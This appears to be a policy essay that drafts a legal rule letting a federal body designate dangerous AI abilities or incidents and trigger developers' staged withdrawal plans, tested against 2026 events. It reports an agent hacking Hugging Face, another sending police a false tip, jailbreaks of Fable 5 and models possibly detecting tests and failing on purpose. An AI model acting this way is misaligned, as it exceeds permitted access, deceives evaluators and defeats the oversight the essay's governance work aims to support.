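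Anthropic's other reason is more useful to a drafter. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. EPA had the same incentive not to list a pollutant when listing it might have closed an industry. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. That seems fair to Anthropic, but it also means a company will keep such a promise only as long as competition allows.

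Version 3.0 also dropped the policy's references to cyber operations without explanation. Weeks later, in April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. That may well have been the right decision, but it did not follow from a published threshold, so outsiders could not have predicted it or held Anthropic to it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes new "tracked" levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to Google DeepMind (2025). The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the levels an improvement but notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

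One company, OpenAI, reached its own trigger in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that tests of an unreleased model called Astra, and expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It reached that conclusion on August 7 and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. By August 18 it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers.

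This is good evidence that a developer will carry out an expensive plan based on its own finding. But OpenAI was also reacting to its agent's breach of Hugging Face in July, so the threshold alone may not have been enough. The company had to improvise much of its response because its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework.

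### Two proposals to put the trigger into law

Skladany argues that if-then commitments are insufficient because they do not apply to every developer, carry no penalties, and leave private firms to decide how much safety is enough. He wants legislators to pass laws now that set different policies for different outcomes. If AI destroys jobs, one set of policies would begin, such as extra unemployment benefits, and if it creates jobs, another would. For the models themselves, he proposes fixed triggers and requirements that increase with a model's power. Once models reached a set benchmark, for example, the law could ban training them on information about human psychological weaknesses. AI researchers proposed a similar idea in a 2024 paper, calling for a blueprint that matched possible conditions to policy responses. The newsletter Transformer compared the paper to if-then commitments.

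The employment branches could work much like the Extended Benefits program, because governments already publish unemployment figures. No official statistic measures how dangerous a model is. Benchmarks are a poor substitute because models have reached the top scores on more and more of them, and a threshold that every new model passes can't distinguish between models. For safety, then, someone has to judge the evidence, which is the reason to use a designation. Skladany does not name an authority to decide whether a model has reached a milestone.

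The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a more detailed rule in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). A developer would need a safety framework that met federal minimum standards if it had begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent $100 million on training in the past year. The framework would have to include the conditions for stopping development or release.

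Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines such a law in use at a fictional company, Unicorn AI. Unicorn tells the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. Federal evaluators get 30 days to test the model in an isolated environment, with tools Unicorn has never seen. They find that its hacking ability crosses a threshold in Unicorn's framework, although the company's tests had placed it just below. An examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to answer with a plan to fix the problem. Under a rule Unicorn wrote for itself, the model stays out of use until the company fixes the problem.

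In this story an official's finding puts the company's own plan into effect, which none of the main laws or bills provides for. Because the story is fiction, it can't show whether evaluators could do this in 30 days. It also has a gap, because the federal evaluators test finished models and not training runs, whereas OpenAI's concern about Astra arose during development. The framework must specify when development has to stop, but until a model is finished, officials would depend mainly on the company's own test results to know when that point had been reached.

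### What the authority would designate

The draft rule below turns the findings letter from the Unicorn story into a designation that applies to every developer. A drafter could have an official designate any of three things.

A regulator can designate a single model quickly and precisely, but the developer could avoid the rule by releasing a slightly different model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argues for regulating developers instead, because a system's abilities also come from its scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools) and the computing power it runs on. A model that was harmless in April might be dangerous in June with better tools. Naming one company's product also risks a dispute like the one Anthropic had with the Defense Department.

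If the regulator designates an ability, the rule applies equally to every developer, but someone has to test models for that ability. The statute could adapt its first listed ability from OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity: finding unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and developing ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Designating a type of incident requires no test of what an AI system can do, because officials can see what happened. The drawback is that an incident of that type has to happen first. The statute could list "an AI system gains access to outside computers without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt".

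The draft lists abilities and incidents, and the authority can add to either list if it gives written reasons. The duties apply to any developer that meets the two tests in the blueprint, and they cover all of that developer's models, including small or old ones and those it uses only internally. Once the authority designates an ability, each developer must state within three days whether any of its models has it, and a false answer carries a heavy penalty.

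### What the standby plan would hold

A developer can undo most restrictions on a model it runs on its own computers, so the plan can have stages that start and stop quickly. Events in 2026 suggest that the time limits are realistic.

| Stage | What the developer does | Time allowed | Evidence that this is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends risky requests to a weaker model or limits them to vetted users; monitors every use of the model with tools | 24 hours | Fable 5 already sent some requests to a weaker model |
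| 2 | Withdraws the public version; keeps access for vetted security teams; moves other customers to an older model | 24 hours | Anthropic cut off access to two models on the day of the June order |
| 3 | Stops internal use and further training, except work on safeguards | 6 hours | OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes |

Measures that the developer takes anyway should not count toward a stage, for the reason courts gave about contingency measures in air pollution plans. The plan should list customers for whom a sudden loss of access would be dangerous, such as hospitals, and the older model each would switch to. It should name the person who gives the order and a deputy on every shift. Once a year, the developer should test how long a withdrawal takes on a copy of the system that no customer uses.

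Protecting the model weights from theft has to be a standing duty outside the plan's stages, because nobody can build that security in a day. Eleven days after its first finding about Astra, OpenAI still had a significant number of research workloads on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Developers also have to keep monitoring equipment in place at all times, even if the plan requires full coverage only during a designation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a substantial expense but a small one compared with withdrawing a product.

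Safety plans for AI go out of date faster than those for steelworks. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. An annual review would miss most of these changes, so the developer should update the plan before it first uses a new model internally. The regulator can read every version because there are roughly five frontier labs, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

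### Who would designate, on what tests, and how fast

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, could make the finding. The Commerce Secretary would then choose the stage, with Stage 1 as the minimum. This separates the scientific question from the decision that imposes costs, though both offices still answer to the same president. A drafter who worries about that could assign the finding to a body whose members serve fixed terms.

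Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, reports that the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 did not follow a systematic evaluation. It came after another company found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had not been involved in earlier testing. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but drew a very different response.

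OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests using two standards of evidence. The company first acted on a "cannot rule out" standard and confirmed its finding 25 days later. In the draft, CAISI would need to meet only the weaker standard to make a provisional designation, because Stage 1 imposes little burden and can be reversed. To confirm the designation, CAISI's testers would use the model without its safety training, as in the Unicorn story, because they need to learn what the model can do for someone who has got past its refusals.

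| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A developer cannot rule out a listed ability, or has a listed incident |
| 1 | The developer must have told CAISI |
| 4 | CAISI must have made a provisional designation or published a refusal; if it has done neither, Stage 1 begins |
| 5 | Stage 1 is working |
| 34 | A provisional designation ends unless CAISI has confirmed it by testing |
| 124 | A confirmed designation ends unless CAISI renews it on fresh evidence |

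The same clock starts when CAISI receives a report from an outsider, such as an auditor or a rival that finds a jailbreak. If the report includes a working demonstration, CAISI should be able to designate the hazard within hours. The Secretary could order Stage 2 or 3 at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. That limit comes from the blueprint by Americans for Responsible Innovation, under which the order stays in force for a fixed period while the court decides.

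CAISI could not meet this timetable reliably today. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically, and calls for at least $100 million a year. If lawmakers do not fund the testing, provisional designations will probably lapse on day 34 for lack of evidence, however serious the danger is.

### The draft rule in 2026

The draft gives mixed results when applied to the main events of the year.

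| Event | What the draft would have done | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Designate the hacking ability and make other developers check their models | Yes |
| June: another company reports a jailbreak of Fable 5 | Start Stage 1 or 2 for every model with the designated ability | About as fast as the real order |
| July: an OpenAI agent hacks Hugging Face | Designate the incident and make all developers tighten controls on their agents | Too late for Hugging Face |
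| July: an agent sends police a false tip | Nothing until someone noticed | No |
| August: OpenAI's finding on Astra | Have Stage 1 working by August 12 | Yes, but OpenAI had already acted |
| November: Moonshot publishes a model's weights | Nothing that could undo the release | No |

If the draft had applied in April, it would have changed little at Anthropic, which had already gone beyond Stage 1. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A designation would have helped at other companies, which would have had three days to say whether their models could also find and exploit such flaws.

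In the June case, the draft rule would have changed the content of the government's response more than its speed. The real order came three days after Fable 5's release, and the draft would not reliably have produced one sooner. But the Secretary could have started with Stage 1, or withdrawn the public version while letting security teams keep their access. The same designation would also have applied to GPT-5.5 if it had the ability. The order would have had to state what would end it, whereas Sexton notes that officials lifted the real restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

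Deadlines for officials cannot shorten the time it takes to detect and report an incident. In July an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so the harm was slight and no designation would have been justified. But Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The draft's clock starts when the developer knows of an incident, so a serious one that stayed hidden for two months would have delayed Stage 1 by two months. The test for hacking ability would not have helped either, because Haiku 4.5 is not a frontier model.

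The remedy is a standing duty to log what agents do on outside websites and to review the logs within a few days. OpenAI has set itself a stricter target of sending an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something concerning. Even that alert depends on the monitors flagging a polite, well-written message to a police website as a problem.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 after removing material on cyberattacks from its training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). One test does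 not prove that the model equals Mythos Preview in real attacks, but anyone could now download a model with strong hacking ability, about seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

Stages 1 to 3 work because the developer controls the computers the model runs on. Once the weights are published, anyone who has the files can run the model on their own or rented machines, copy it, and train it further to remove its refusals. The developer cannot cut off access and does not know who has a copy. A recall order would work only on people who chose to obey it, and they are the least likely to misuse the model.

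Published weights therefore need a safeguard at all times, like the chemical store on the dye works' river, which needed a containment wall all year. A developer covered by the draft would have to let CAISI test a model for 30 days before publishing its weights, and could not publish them while the model had a designated ability. The ban on publishing is the harshest part of the rule because it could keep the strongest open models from researchers and small firms for as long as the designation lasted. The authority should therefore review the ban whenever a comparable model becomes public.

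Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after releasing the model. A regulator with authority over Moonshot could have acted in that time, since a provisional designation takes four days. An American regulator had no such authority. It could at most have restricted American cloud companies from hosting the model, or designated the model's availability as a hazard that activates standby plans at power companies and hospitals to install security updates faster. The potential victims would hold those plans, which would be useful whoever had released the weights.

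Once similar weights are public, restricting a company's own model also prevents less harm, because attackers can use the public weights instead. This lowers the share of the loss that the plan prevents in the threshold formula, so a designation that made sense in April might not be worth renewing in November.

### Objections and replies

Khan raises the most serious practical objection, that nobody has agreed how to test for the dangers. She examined OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law and found that it relied on methods that do not yet exist. There is no accepted measure of loss of control or of AI that speeds up its own development, and even tests for hacking and weapons lack agreed methods. Definitions also take a long time to settle. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, regulators still had not settled what counts as a reportable "critical" incident.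 Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

This argument is strong against a measured trigger but weaker against a designation, because an official can weigh imperfect tests together with expert opinion, as OpenAI did within a few days. Hacking is also the easiest ability to verify, because an attack either works on a test system or does not. The draft therefore begins with hacking and relies on incidents for loss of control. The objection holds for biological weapons, because nobody can safely test the final result and any designation would rest on disputed estimates of how much a model helps.

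Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic says it cannot make guarantees about technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. This undermines negative results much more than positive ones, because a model could fail on purpose but cannot fake an attack that breaks into a secure system. The draft should therefore never let a negative result end a designation by itself, and CAISI should compare test results with records of what the model did in ordinary use. Neither step helps with a new model that has no record and hides its ability well.

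Even a prompt designation may come too late. At $50 a run, an attacker with $50,000 could make a thousand attempts during the five days that the ordinary timetable allows. The fast route for reports with a working demonstration reduces this risk, but attackers may still find a jailbreak before anyone reports it. The rule gains the most time when the developer reports before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI could have done with Mythos Preview and Astra, and gains none against stolen or published weights.

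The draft makes weight security, activity logs and an on-call team standing duties because these measures are cheap or slow to set up. It does not require every safeguard to stay on all the time, even though the companies are few and rich, because a permanent version of Stage 2 or 3 would amount to a ban. Sexton goes further and wants a mandatory review of every frontier model before it comes out, with the power to block release. Such a review could work alongside the draft but not replace it, because people find jailbreaks and build better tools after release.

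A designation also addresses Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment, which was that it would not stop alone while rivals carried on. A designation would bind every covered developer on the same day. Foreign developers remain a problem, and developers would still have some incentive, though a weaker one than before, not to look too closely, because a developer that runs fewer tests has less to report. The main protections against that are CAISI's own testing and the low cost of Stage 1.

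The last objection is that general law may suffice. Officials stopped Fable 5 within three days under export controls, and OpenAI's proposal would leave companies liable for severe harms. But liability applies only after the damage is done, and a catastrophe could cost more than a company can pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* asks for a clearly defined procedure to restrict or pause a model, which the June order lacked. If Congress passes nothing, the Commerce Department could get part of the benefit by asking developers to file withdrawal plans voluntarily. If officials used export controls again, they could then order something more precise than a ban on foreign users.
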